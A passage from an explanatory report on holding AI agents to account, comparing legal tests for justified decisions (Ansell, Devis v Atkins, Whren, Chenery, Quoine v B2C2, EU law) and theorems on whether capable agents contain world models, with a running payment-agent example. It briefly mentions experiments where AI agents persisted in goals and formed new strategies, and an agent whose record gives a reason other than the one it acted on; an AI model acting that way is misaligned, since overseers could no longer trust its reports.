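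The therapy assistant's first response shows what can happen when the list of reasons is incomplete. Every reason on the list justified protecting the patient's location, yet doing nothing was a serious failure. The logic worked correctly, but nobody had included foreseeable harm as a reason to act.

A listed reason can also be bad. Suppose the company rebuilds its payment agent along these lines and enters the rule "if the sender's address is unfamiliar, freeze the payment", with priority over paying invoices on time. The agent will then freeze a payment even after the supplier has confirmed the address, and the freeze will be internally justified. An auditor can at least read the rule, see that it relies on a proxy and add an exception, which would be much harder if the rule were encoded in a neural network. But if an employee enters the threshold for a second signature as £5,000 instead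 of £50,000, the module will apply the wrong figure every time, and the auditor will notice only by comparing it with the company's policy.

The system also has to recognise when a rule applies. Before it can reason about foreseeable harm, some component, possibly a neural network, must detect from a patient's message that harm is foreseeable. Similarly, the Guard must determine whether a specific action will amount to "reporting the risk". Jahn and colleagues accept that this check may be only probabilistic in some settings. They have proof-of-concept implementations for reinforcement learning and for language models, and they plan to test how reliably a full version keeps to its limits and how well it learns from human advisors.

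They also acknowledge that the quality of the system's reasons depends on the quality of the feedback. An advisor usually sees only part of the situation and may share the prejudices of the people around them. Jahn and his co-authors mention a related problem with Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million moral judgments from members of the public. It predicted such judgments accurately but showed systematic biases. Writing the reasons down would make some biases easier to spot but would not remove them.

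Feedback can also miss errors that happen to lead to the right action. In the formal description of GRACE, the advisor gives feedback only when the system has done something impermissible. If the agent with the mistyped threshold froze a payment that intruders had redirected, an advisor who knew about the hijack would see a theft prevented and have nothing to correct. The error would go uncorrected until it held up a genuine invoice. A company could catch it earlier by asking the advisor to also review a sample of correct decisions and the reasons the Moral Module recorded for them.

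## Do accountability rules look at the facts, the information available or the reasons given?

A company can choose how to review its payment agent, but established rules limit what courts and tribunals may consider when they review a decision. Some rules allow a decision-maker to rely on a fact that nobody knew at the time. Others limit the review to the information available at the time, or to the reasons the decision-maker gave.

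### What accountability requires

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a manager, a journalist, a court or a parliament, and the consequences can range from fines to bad publicity. Bovens includes consequences because without them an actor would only be volunteering information. Publishing records is not enough for accountability, since nobody in particular has to examine them.

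This definition leaves open what counts as a good justification. The political scientist Johan Olsen, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, says accountability involves establishing the facts and assessing both the conduct and the reasons given for it. A forum has to decide what to do when the facts support the conduct but the reasons given don't.

A payment agent fits Bovens's definition only partly. It can report what it did and answer questions, but it has no money or career to lose. If a freeze makes a supplier pay its staff late, the supplier will complain to the company. The company is therefore the actor in Bovens's sense, and the account it gives includes the agent's records.

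### Two managers and their secrets

English courts reached opposite results in two cases about managers whose employers learned of possible dishonesty only after dismissing them. In *Boston Deep Sea Fishing and Ice Co v Ansell* (1888), a fishing company dismissed its managing director for alleged misconduct, then discovered that he had also taken a secret commission from a shipbuilder when ordering boats for the company. He claimed damages for wrongful dismissal. The Court of Appeal held that the commission justified the dismissal, although the company hadn't known about it at the time.

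Ansell's claim was for breach of contract, so the court had to decide whether he still had a right to his job. He had lost that right by taking the commission, whether or not the company knew about it. Damages would have compensated him for losing something he had no right to keep, and would have rewarded him for hiding the payment. An employer can therefore win in contract law by relying on a fact it didn't know when it acted, although the constable Dadson lost in criminal law when he tried to do the same.

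Courts apply the same principle to other contracts. A party that gives a bad reason for refusing to perform can usually rely later on a good one that existed at the time. In *Heisler v Anglo-Dal* (1954), Lord Justice Somervell suggested an exception for problems that the other side could have fixed if told about them.

In *W Devis & Sons Ltd v Atkins* (1977), a company dismissed Atkins, its abattoir manager, for refusing to follow its policy on buying animals. It then received information suggesting that he had been dishonest. His claim was for unfair dismissal, which Parliament had made unlawful in 1971. Under the statute, the tribunal had to decide whether the employer acted reasonably in treating its reason as sufficient for dismissal. The House of Lords held that information the employer did not have when it dismissed him could not make its decision reasonable.

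An employer cannot escape this rule by staying ignorant, because a tribunal can also consider what the employer ought to have known. The rule gives employers a reason to investigate before they dismiss anyone. If later discoveries could make a dismissal fair, an employer could dismiss first and search for grounds afterwards. The Lords did allow such discoveries to affect compensation, which has to be just and equitable, so a manager whose dishonesty was discovered after his dismissal could win his case and receive nothing.

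Unfair dismissal also depends on the employer's actual reason. In *Abernethy v Mott, Hay and Anderson* (1974), Lord Justice Cairns defined the reason for a dismissal as the facts the employer knew, or the beliefs it held, that caused it to dismiss the employee. An employer that had good grounds for dismissal can therefore lose the case if it dismissed the employee for a different reason. This requirement resembles Gardner's test of justification, under which a reason justifies an action only if the person acted for that reason.

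### The retreat through northern Norway

In the autumn of 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic was retreating from Soviet forces through Finnmark, in the far north of Norway. He ordered his troops to remove the inhabitants and destroy their homes so that a pursuing army would find no shelter. The large-scale pursuit he feared never came. In 1948 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg accepted that, in hindsight, the destruction might well have been unnecessary. It convicted Rendulic of other crimes but acquitted him of this charge because, given the situation as it appeared to him, he could honestly have concluded that military necessity required the destruction.

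Lawyers now call this the Rendulic rule. It protects commanders who have to decide quickly on incomplete reports from being punished in hindsight for bad luck. The tribunal's wording emphasised honest judgement, which by itself might excuse a careless commander. Later statements of the rule are stricter. When the United Kingdom ratified the 1977 protocol on the protection of war victims, it declared that commanders have to base their decisions on their assessment of the information reasonably available to them.

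Rendulic needed the rule because the facts did not justify his actions. The reverse case is a commander who shells a village for no good reason and happens to destroy a hidden arsenal. By the same logic, the arsenal would not make the decision a good one, though the tribunal did not have to decide such a case.

### Police officers with other motives

American police officers can justify a stop by what they knew, even if they acted for some other reason. In *Whren v United States* (1996), plain-clothes officers were patrolling an area of Washington, DC, known for drug dealing. They saw a truck wait for more than 20 seconds at a stop sign, turn without signalling and drive off fast. When they stopped it, one of them saw bags of crack cocaine in a passenger's hands. The defendants said that the officers had used traffic violations as a pretext to look for drugs.

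The Supreme Court unanimously held that this did not matter. The stop was reasonable under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches and seizures, because the officers had probable cause (sufficient grounds) to believe that the driver had broken traffic law. The Court added that a driver singled out because of race could rely on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

*Devenpeck v Alford* (2004) extended this approach to officers who name the wrong offence. Jerome Alford had stopped behind a disabled car in Washington State with his headlights flashing, and state troopers suspected him of impersonating a police officer. They found him recording their conversation and arrested him for that, although recording the police at the roadside was not a crime under state law. The Supreme Court held that the arrest was lawful if the facts known to the troopers gave them probable cause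 for any offence, including impersonation. It sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether those facts did.

Under *Whren* and *Devenpeck*, the information officers have when they act must justify a stop or arrest, whatever their motive. If officers stop a car without grounds and then find drugs, the drugs do not justify the stop.

The Court wanted the same conduct to have the same legal result regardless of the officer's thoughts, which are hard to prove. In *Devenpeck*, it also worried that a rule based on the stated offence would encourage officers to give no reason for an arrest, or to list every offence they could think of. The defendants in *Whren* raised the serious objection that traffic rules are so detailed that almost every driver breaks one, so an officer can find a lawful ground for stopping nearly anyone. The easier it is to find a lawful ground for an action, the less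 a rule that ignores the actor's reasons protects people from arbitrary treatment.

### Agencies that gave the wrong reason

American courts are much stricter about the reasons government agencies give. The managers of a utility company bought some of its preferred shares while it was being reorganised. The Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them exchange these for shares in the reorganised company, as other shareholders could. It said that earlier court decisions forbade managers to profit in this way. In *SEC v Chenery Corp* (1943), the Supreme Court found that those decisions did not forbid it. The Commission might have justified the same result from its own experience of company reorganisations, but it had not given that reason. The Court held that courts must judge an agency's order on the grounds the agency gave when it made the order.

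The Commission then made the same order again, this time relying on its experience, and the Court upheld it in 1947. The rule delayed the outcome by several years. Its purpose was to keep the decision with the body to which Congress had given it, because judges who could supply better reasons of their own would be making the decision themselves.

*Department of Commerce v New York* (2019) deals with an agency whose stated reason was not its real one. The Secretary of Commerce, Wilbur Ross, decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department wanted the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Internal records showed he had wanted the question since soon after taking office, and that his staff had looked for a department to request it.

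The Supreme Court found that the evidence before Ross could reasonably support adding the question. But five of the nine justices found that his explanation did not match the record and seemed contrived, and the Court sent the decision back. The census went ahead without the question. Officials may have unstated reasons, and courts do not normally investigate what they were thinking. But here the records already showed the mismatch, and the Court said that accepting an invented reason would defeat the purpose of requiring one.

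This rule can overturn a decision that the facts support. That drawback is acceptable when the forum cannot easily tell whether a decision was right and has to rely on the quality of the explanation. It is less acceptable when delay is dangerous, for example if a court ordered a company to release money to thieves until someone corrected the paperwork.

### A trading program that charged 250 times the market price

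A program may make a decision without anyone knowing about it, as happened in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a Singapore Court of Appeal case. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, where B2C2 traded using software designed almost entirely by one of B2C2's directors, Maxime Boonen.

Quoine also placed about 98% of the exchange's market-making orders, the standing offers to buy and sell that keep a market going. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but neglected to update the program that placed those orders. The program could no longer receive prices from other exchanges, so it stopped offering to trade ether (ETH) for bitcoin (BTC). Over the next six days the existing offers ran down. On 19 April the thin market caused Quoine's system to flag two customers who had borrowed ether and might be unable to repay it. It then automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best price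 on offer.

B2C2's software normally calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Boonen had foreseen that there might be too few orders, and had given the software a fallback price of 10 BTC for 1 ETH to keep it running. In 13 trades, the customers' accounts bought about 309 ETH for about 3,092 BTC. At the market rate of about 0.04 BTC for 1 ETH, they would have paid about 12 BTC. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

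Quoine argued that its customers had bought by mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one party is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other party knows it. If the other party didn't know of the mistake but should have, a court can set the contract aside, provided that party also behaved unconscionably. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades while they were happening.

Four of the five judges examined what the programmer, Boonen, knew. They reasoned that B2C2's software was deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so its behaviour reflected his choices. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would accept his fallback price, and whether he was trying to exploit this. They also counted anything he learned before the trades took place, because otherwise a trader could discover a fault in the market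 and profit by leaving its program running.

The evidence favoured Boonen. He had chosen the fallback price mainly to keep the software working and protect B2C2 in unusual conditions, and he had lowered it twice. He knew nothing about Quoine's failed update. When he saw the trades the next morning, he sent Quoine an e-mail headed "Major Quoine database breakdown", but by then the contracts existed. The majority also thought the customers had been wrong about how the exchange would operate, not about any term of the contracts. They held that Quoine had broken its agreement with B2C2 by cancelling the trades.

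Quoine asked the judges to imagine that the traders had met on an exchange floor just before the deal. The majority found this artificial because the traders had chosen to let their programs deal without a last look.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought the majority's test was almost impossible to satisfy. Under it, Boonen would have had to foresee the breakdown or believe that every possible trade at his fallback price must be a mistake. Mance would instead have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning the circumstances of these trades. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, as Boonen did the next morning. Mance would have let Quoine undo the trades, since nobody had shown that this would harm anyone else, and B2C2 would lose only a windfall.

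The majority's approach gives traders certainty and suits a program whose author chose the relevant number, but it would be much harder to apply to a language model. The trial judge had remarked that the law would need to develop for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". In the misread rule example, nobody told the payment agent that the threshold was £5,000, so asking its developers what they intended would not explain the freeze. Mance's test does not depend on how a program reached its output, but it gives the imaginary trader facts that nobody had at the time, which brings it close to objectivism.

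### Standards for agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose that liability should not depend on a program's state of mind. Many rules make liability depend on intent. Ayres and Balkin argue that current AI programs do not have intentions in the way people do, so under those rules a company might escape liability by replacing an employee with a program.

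Their remedy uses two techniques that courts already apply to people and corporations. A court can presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, or it can apply an objective standard such as reasonable care, regardless of what anyone intended. In both cases, the people and companies that design, train or use the program bear the liability. Where a human would be liable only for acting recklessly or knowingly, a company using AI would be liable for failing to take reasonable care. People who already owe a higher duty, such as trustees, would still owe it when they delegate the work to a program.

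Ayres and Balkin defend this difference between people and programs by arguing that rules about a speaker's state of mind protect free speech, whereas a program has no liberty to protect and no fear of being sued. An American politician who sues for libel, for example, must show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Without this rule, people would say less for fear of paying for every honest mistake. In *Counterman v Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court gave a similar reason for requiring prosecutors to show that people accused of making threats had some awareness of how others would take their words.

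One objection to liability is that readers have an interest in receiving a program's output. Ayres and Balkin reply that a person who knowingly libels someone doesn't escape liability just because the public wants to read the libel. A more practical worry is that fear of liability could make developers block useful output. Ayres and Balkin answer that a negligence standard is flexible because it requires only reasonable precautions.

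Suppose someone asks a language model to list another person's crimes and it invents several. Ayres and Balkin would treat the model as a product that may have a faulty design rather than as a careless journalist, since it does not research a story and check its sources. They would examine how its makers chose the training data, filtered and tested the output, and warned users. This moves the inquiry from a single output to the choices that made such outputs more or less likely.

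In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) see more use for the idea of intention. They cite experiments in which AI agents persisted in their goals and formed new strategies, and they propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. They do not think this requires making the system a legal person. Evidence about an agent's goals would matter more under their approach than it does under a standard of reasonable care.

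### Duties to explain automated decisions in the EU

European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of certain fully automated decisions. Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), they can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" if the decision has a legal effect on them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The leading case, summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because her credit standing was insufficient according to an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The contract would have cost only €10 a month, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025). An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to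 give her meaningful information about the decision, and the case then reached the Court of Justice.

The Court held that an explanation must allow the person to understand and challenge the decision. The firm had to describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data, in terms she could follow. It did not have to hand over the algorithm, and a complicated formula would not have been a sufficient explanation. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* notes that, where trade secrets prevent disclosure, a court can examine the material in private.

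The word "actually" matters because it excludes a plausible explanation made up afterwards. In this respect the ruling resembles *Department of Commerce v New York*, although it concerns what a firm must tell a customer and does not make the refusal invalid. The ruling also assumes that the firm knows how its system reached the result, which is much harder to establish for a language model than for a scoring formula.

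Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on certain "high-risk" systems. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains that the organisation using the system, not its developer, must describe the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Unlike the GDPR right, this one can also apply when a person makes the final decision with the system's help.

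Most of the Act, including Article 86, has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. For the systems that Article 86 covers, those rules now apply from 2 December 2027, so the right probably has little practical effect until then. Even after that date, the Act will cover most systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly. An unchanged credit-scoring system could therefore stay outside Article 86 for years, while the GDPR continues to apply to it.

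Neither right would help the supplier in the running case much. The GDPR protects people, so a supplier that is a company has no claim under it. A self-employed supplier might have one, but she would have to show that a short delay in payment affected her significantly. The AI Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that assess people's creditworthiness, except those that detect financial fraud.

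### Product liability

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a person injured by a faulty product can claim compensation without proving anyone's reasons for acting. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that the claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect. In deciding this, a court can consider how the product continues to learn after its release and the effect of software updates that the manufacturer controls.

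The purpose is to compensate people without making them work out what went wrong inside a company they know little about. Information still matters as evidence. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant records, and Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) notes that a court can presume a product defective if the manufacturer does not. A log showing that an agent regularly misread numbers could help prove a defect, but the claimant would not have to show why the agent misread them.

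The new directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies only to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still governs until then and, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), will continue to cover products released before that date. Each member state must also pass its own legislation. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* found that only Hungary had done so by June 2026, and Matheson reported on 4 December that Ireland had not yet published a draft. In the United Kingdom, the Law Commission is consulting until 14 January 2027 on a proposal to treat software similarly.

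The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to fill gaps in ordinary liability law. Micallef Grimaud (2026), in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, reports that the Commission withdrew the draft in the second half of 2025. Fault-based claims therefore remain largely a matter of national law.

### The misread rule under each test

In the misread-rule case, the agent knew nothing of the hijack and froze the payment because it misread a £50,000 threshold as £5,000. Suppose the supplier complains about the delay, and by then everyone knows the money would have gone to thieves. Like the criminal-law tests, these accountability rules apply to the freeze only by analogy.

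| What the forum examines | Model | Verdict on the freeze |
|---|---|---|
| The facts, including later discoveries | *Ansell* | Justified, unless an exception applies |
| The information available | Rendulic rule, *Devis v Atkins* | Not justified |
| The facts known, whatever the motive | *Whren*, *Devenpeck* | Not justified |
| The reasons given at the time | *Chenery* | Not justified, but the company can freeze the payment again |
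| What the people behind the program knew | Singapore Court of Appeal, majority | The hijack gives the company no defence |
| Reasonable care in design and use | Ayres and Balkin | Depends on how the company tested and supervised the agent |
| Defect and damage | Product liability | Possibly a defect, but no claim |

Under *Ansell*, the company could rely on the hijack even though it had only just discovered it. Somervell's exception might weaken this defence. If the company had told the supplier about the hijack, the supplier could have given details of a safe account and received its money on time. Freezing the payment over a missing signature gave the supplier no chance to do this.

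Under *Devis v Atkins*, the freeze was unreasonable on the information available, and the company should have to correct the agent's reading of its rules. But compensation can reflect facts discovered later. A tribunal might award the supplier little or nothing, because without the freeze its money would have gone to thieves.

Under the rule in *Whren* and *Devenpeck*, the freeze in the misread rule case would still be unjustified, because the facts the agent knew gave no ground for it. The freeze in the idle warning case would be justified, because the agent had read the bank's fraud report, even though it froze the payment as a supposed duplicate. A company that adopted this rule would approve freezes like the second one every time and never learn that its agent was ignoring fraud reports.

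Under *Chenery*, the company could not defend the original freeze by citing the hijack, because the agent's record mentioned only a missing signature. It could, however, make a new decision to hold the payment and give the hijack as its reason, and it should do so before lifting the old freeze so that the money stays safe. The agent's record is wrong but apparently sincere, so the problem in *Department of Commerce v New York* does not arise. It would arise in the idle warning if the agent's log cited the bank's report.

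A court that followed the Singapore majority would ask what the people who set up or ran the agent knew. None of them knew of the hijack, so the company could not claim to have acted on it. If a tester had noticed the misreading a week earlier and left the agent running, the company would have to answer for what the tester knew.

Ayres and Balkin would presume that the agent intended the foreseeable consequences of its action, so they would give it no credit for preventing the theft. When an agent freezes an ordinary invoice, it can foresee a late payment but not that it will stop thieves. Under their standard of reasonable care, a forum would ask whether the company had tested the agent on invoices between £5,000 and £50,000, which would have revealed the mistake at once. But negligence normally requires damage, and this freeze prevented a loss.

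Product liability has the same limitation. An agent that misreads its instructions may well be defective, but the new directive allows claims only by natural persons, and mainly for injury, damage to property and lost data. Even a self-employed supplier could not use it to recover the cost of a late payment.

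## Does reliable behaviour show that an agent represents the relevant facts?

Several rules that courts and tribunals apply depend on what the decision-maker knew. A company that cannot read its payment agent's internal states might try to infer what the agent knew from its record. If the agent has frozen hijacked payments and released genuine ones for years, it presumably represents hijacks somehow. Some theorems support such inferences, but they require much more than a good record under familiar conditions.

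### What the good regulator theorem proves

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the paper "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat does for a room. People often cite the paper as proof that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it.

The theorem itself is much weaker. As Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) explain in *General agents contain world models*, it concerns regulators that minimise a system's entropy, which measures how unpredictable the system is. Under several strong assumptions, such a regulator responds to each state of the system in a fixed way, never at random. Conant and Ashby interpreted this fixed set of responses as a model, but the response could be the same in every state. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal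 world models*, give the theorem a still weaker reading, that at least one of the best regulators works this way.

If one invoice in ten thousand comes from a hijacked account, an agent that releases every payment is right 99.99% of the time without representing anything about hijacks. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) avoids this problem by excluding tests on which one answer is almost always correct.

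### What relying on the address costs

The more recent theorems replace "good regulator" with a measure called regret. An agent's regret is the difference between its average result and the result the best policy would achieve with the same information. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation.

An agent that freezes payments because of an unfamiliar address can have zero regret. Suppose fraudsters target a company so heavily that 1% of its invoices come from hijacked accounts. Intruders write from an unfamiliar address 90% of the time, and genuine suppliers 1%. As before, releasing a hijacked payment costs £8,000 and freezing a genuine one costs £200. The agent sees only the address. Then all the suppliers move to a new e-mail provider, so every invoice arrives from an unfamiliar address.

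| Policy | Average cost per invoice before the move | Average cost per invoice after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze unfamiliar addresses | £9.98 | £198 |
| Release everything | £80 | £80 |
| Freeze everything | £198 | £198 |

Before the move, this agent's regret is zero because nobody who sees only the address can do better, even though the agent represents a proxy and not the hijack. After the move, its regret is £118 per invoice because it freezes everything when it should release everything. So zero regret in one environment doesn't show that an agent represents the relevant fact.

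### Why robust agents need a causal model

Richens and Everitt ask what an agent must have learned if its regret stays low when its environment changes. They describe the agent's task with a causal influence diagram, a network in which circles stand for facts about the world, a square for the agent's decision, and a diamond for the agent's utility, meaning how good the outcome is by its own standard. Solid arrows run from causes to effects, and dashed arrows run to the decision from what the agent observes beforehand. In the payment agent's diagram, a solid arrow runs from the hijack to the address, and a dashed arrow runs from the address to the decision. Arrows also run from the hijack and the decision to utility.

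A causal model of the environment specifies which facts directly cause which others, and the probability of each fact given its direct causes. Richens and Everitt prove that an agent with zero regret across a large set of changes to its environment must have learned the causal model of everything that affects its utility. The changes include fixing a variable at some value, shifting it by a set amount, and mixing such changes at random. The agent receives a description of each change but cannot retrain. If its regret is small but not zero, it must have learned an approximate model, which may omit weak causal links and whose errors grow in proportion to the regret.

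The move to a new e-mail provider shows why the direction of the causal arrows matters. Before the move, about 48% of the invoices from unfamiliar addresses were fraudulent. If hijacks cause unfamiliar addresses, giving every supplier a new address leaves the hijack rate at 1%, and the agent should release everything. If unfamiliar addresses caused hijacks, perhaps because new mailboxes were badly secured, the move would raise the rate to 48%, and the agent should freeze everything. The records from before the move fit both possibilities equally well. An agent could respond correctly to one such change by luck, but to do so across a large enough set of changes, it must have got the direction right.

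The proof extracts the model from the points where the agent changes its decision. Suppose that after the move a tester takes over a random share of the accounts and tells the agent how large the share is. A perfect agent will release everything while the share is small, then switch to freezing when the overall chance of a hijack passes the break-even point of 2.44%. If it switches when the tester's share reaches 1.45%, an observer who knows the costs can calculate that the natural hijack rate is 1%. Richens and Everitt's algorithm finds such switching points for many combinations of changes, and together they determine all the model's arrows and probabilities.

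An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. If its regret is at most £1 per invoice, the tester can infer the hijack rate from the switching point to within about 0.01 percentage points. If its regret is at most £10, the margin is about 0.12 percentage points. The agent that reacts to unfamiliar addresses freezes everything no matter how many accounts the tester takes over, so the tester can't infer anything about the hijack rate from its choices.

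The theorem has some technical exceptions, such as finely balanced environments in which a variable affects how much the outcome varies but not its average. It also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the facts on which its utility depends. A freeze meets this assumption because it has no effect on whether intruders control the account. The assumption fails when an agent's questions to suppliers change what happens next, but *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result to such cases in 2025.

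The range of changes the agent has to handle is a more serious limitation in practice. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. To assess their risks well without trial and error, she must know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause their symptoms. We have good reason to credit her with that knowledge if she assesses risks well in many different wards, but not if she has only worked in one.

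### Recovering a model from choices among goals

Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the agent's goals instead. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. These probabilities never change, the agent can always see which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. A goal can require several steps in a fixed order and can allow alternative sequences. A maintenance robot's goal, for example, might be either to repair a machine step by step or to find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

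They measure the agent's shortfall as a proportion, the failure rate δ. An agent with a failure rate of 10% achieves every goal, up to some maximum depth *n*, at least 90% as often as the best possible agent would. Let *P* be the true probability that a certain action leads from one state to another. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can estimate *P* from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

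√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Suppose a supplier answers a query within a day 80% of the time, and the agent's failure rate is 10%. If the agent can handle goals of depth 101, we can estimate the 80% from its choices to within about 6 percentage points. At a depth of 401, the error is at most 3 points. The error also shrinks as the failure rate falls, but even an agent that usually fails must have learned an accurate model if it meets the bound for deep enough goals.

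The proof uses goals that force the agent to bet. An observer tells the agent to send ten queries. The agent succeeds if it presses button A first and then gets at most seven replies, or if it presses button B first and then gets more than seven. At a reply rate of 80%, the chance of more than seven replies is about 68%, so a good agent presses B. If the observer raises the threshold from seven to eight, the chance of exceeding it is only about 38%, so a good agent presses A. The switch at eight out of ten indicates a reply rate of around 80%. Longer series of queries give finer estimates, so the error falls as the depth increases.

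Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents that did not meet the theorem's conditions. In a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, every agent they trained failed completely at some goals. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. As the agents learned to handle deeper goals, this error fell at roughly the rate the theorem predicts.

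### Agents that look one step ahead

The theorem doesn't apply to agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues call these agents myopic, and prove that even a perfect one's behaviour may reveal nothing about the probabilities in its environment. For example, if an agent wants a supplier to have been paid by the next step, and releasing the payment is the only way to achieve that, it will do so whether transfers succeed 99% of the time or 1%. A goal with several steps can make the agent compare a series of uncertain outcomes with an alternative, and its choice then depends on how likely those outcomes are.

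An agent that freezes or releases each invoice and then moves on to the next is much closer to a myopic agent than to one that plans an investigation. The 2025 theorem therefore implies little about the agent that reacts to unfamiliar addresses, however many invoices it has handled. The 2024 theorem covers single decisions, but only if the agent's regret stays low when conditions change, and this agent's regret does not stay low.

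### Is a recoverable model a representation?

Richens and colleagues say that even when the 2025 theorem applies, it proves only that the agent's policy encodes a model. It doesn't show that the agent uses the model, for example to plan, or establish what the agent knows. The policy could be an enormous table that lists the right first action for every goal. An observer could recover the reply rate of 80% by looking up enough entries, although no entry states that rate and the table does no calculation with it.

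Whether such a table represents the reply rate depends on what counts as representing. In *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, Shea contrasts instrumentalist and realist accounts. On instrumentalist accounts, a system represents something if its behaviour shows a certain pattern. Realist accounts require real internal states that the system calculates with. An instrumentalist could accept the theorem as very strong evidence of representation. But a company that wants to know whether its agent could use an internal state carrying information about the hijack needs the realist notion, and would have to look inside the agent.

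The recovered model also describes the environment as it is, which may differ from the agent's own view of it. Richens and colleagues show that the same method recovers the agent's own model if we assume that its choices nearly maximise its chance of success according to that model. But this already assumes that the agent has a model.

### What later theorems add

The 2025 theorem assumed an agent that never chooses at random and sees its whole environment. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions, provided that the failure rate is below one half. The goals in the proof concern what actually happens, so an agent that sees little of its environment can achieve one without knowing it. If the goals concerned only what the agent can observe, it might not need to know the underlying probabilities. So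 if a company tells an agent only to avoid complaints in its inbox, the agent has less need to track hijacks than if it has to get money to the right people.

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether any imperfect agent could meet the 2025 condition for every goal. They prove that an imperfect agent that chooses each action from the current state alone will exceed any given failure rate below 100% on some sufficiently deep goal. They therefore certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, a transition being a step from one state to another after a given action. For the supplier who answers 80% of queries, an agent with a failure rate of 1% on goals of depth 100 must have an estimate within about 0.7 percentage points of the true rate, while the 2025 bound allows an error of nearly 6. But their algorithm compares the agent's choices with the true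 probability, so the tester must already know it. They also prove that a model built from the agent's behaviour must be wrong somewhere outside the certified transitions. An agent's skill at chasing late replies is not evidence that it knows how often a phone call exposes a hijack.

Yamin and colleagues study agents that have to work out which conditions they are in. Suppose two invoices look identical on the day they fall due, but last week the bank reported that intruders had taken over one of the accounts. The two invoices call for different actions, so an agent that handles both nearly perfectly must have something different in its memory in each case. The theorem does not establish what that difference is. If the first e-mail from the hijacked account came from an unfamiliar address, the agent could tell the cases apart just by remembering the address, which is only a proxy for the takeover.

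Nayebi's result is similar but assumes only that the agent scores well on average. Suppose one history makes a hijack 90% likely and another makes it 10% likely, and the agent has to bet on whether a hijack happened. If its memory doesn't distinguish the two histories, it loses at least 44% of the success it could have had, averaged over the pair. This loss would be obvious in a test made up entirely of such pairs, but if only one pair in a thousand is of this kind, the overall loss can be as low as 0.04% and easy to overlook. Nayebi points out that no theorem can show that an agent must draw distinctions its tasks never test.

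An agent with a single goal is at the other extreme. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate how much someone who knows nothing about the environment would learn about it from the agent's best policy. If there are *n* states and *m* possible actions, the answer is exactly *n* log *m* bits. With ten states and two actions, that is ten bits, or one yes-or-no answer per state, whereas a full description of the environment would require 180 probabilities. An agent can therefore do one job perfectly while knowing very little about its environment.

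### Bob's fire and a formal definition of intention

An agent could represent hijacks and still freeze a payment for some other purpose. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) uses causal influence diagrams to define the intention with which an agent acts. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some alternative action would be just as good for the agent with that outcome guaranteed.

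In one of their examples, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. In the diagram, arrows run from his decision to the insurance payment and to the car, but only the payment has an arrow to his utility. Suppose the payment is worth £10,000 to him. If he would receive it even without a fire, leaving the garage alone would be worth as much to him as burning it down, so he intends to cause the payment. If instead Alice's car would be destroyed even without a fire, leaving the garage alone would still be worth nothing to him, so the loss of the car is a side effect that he foresees but doesn't intend.

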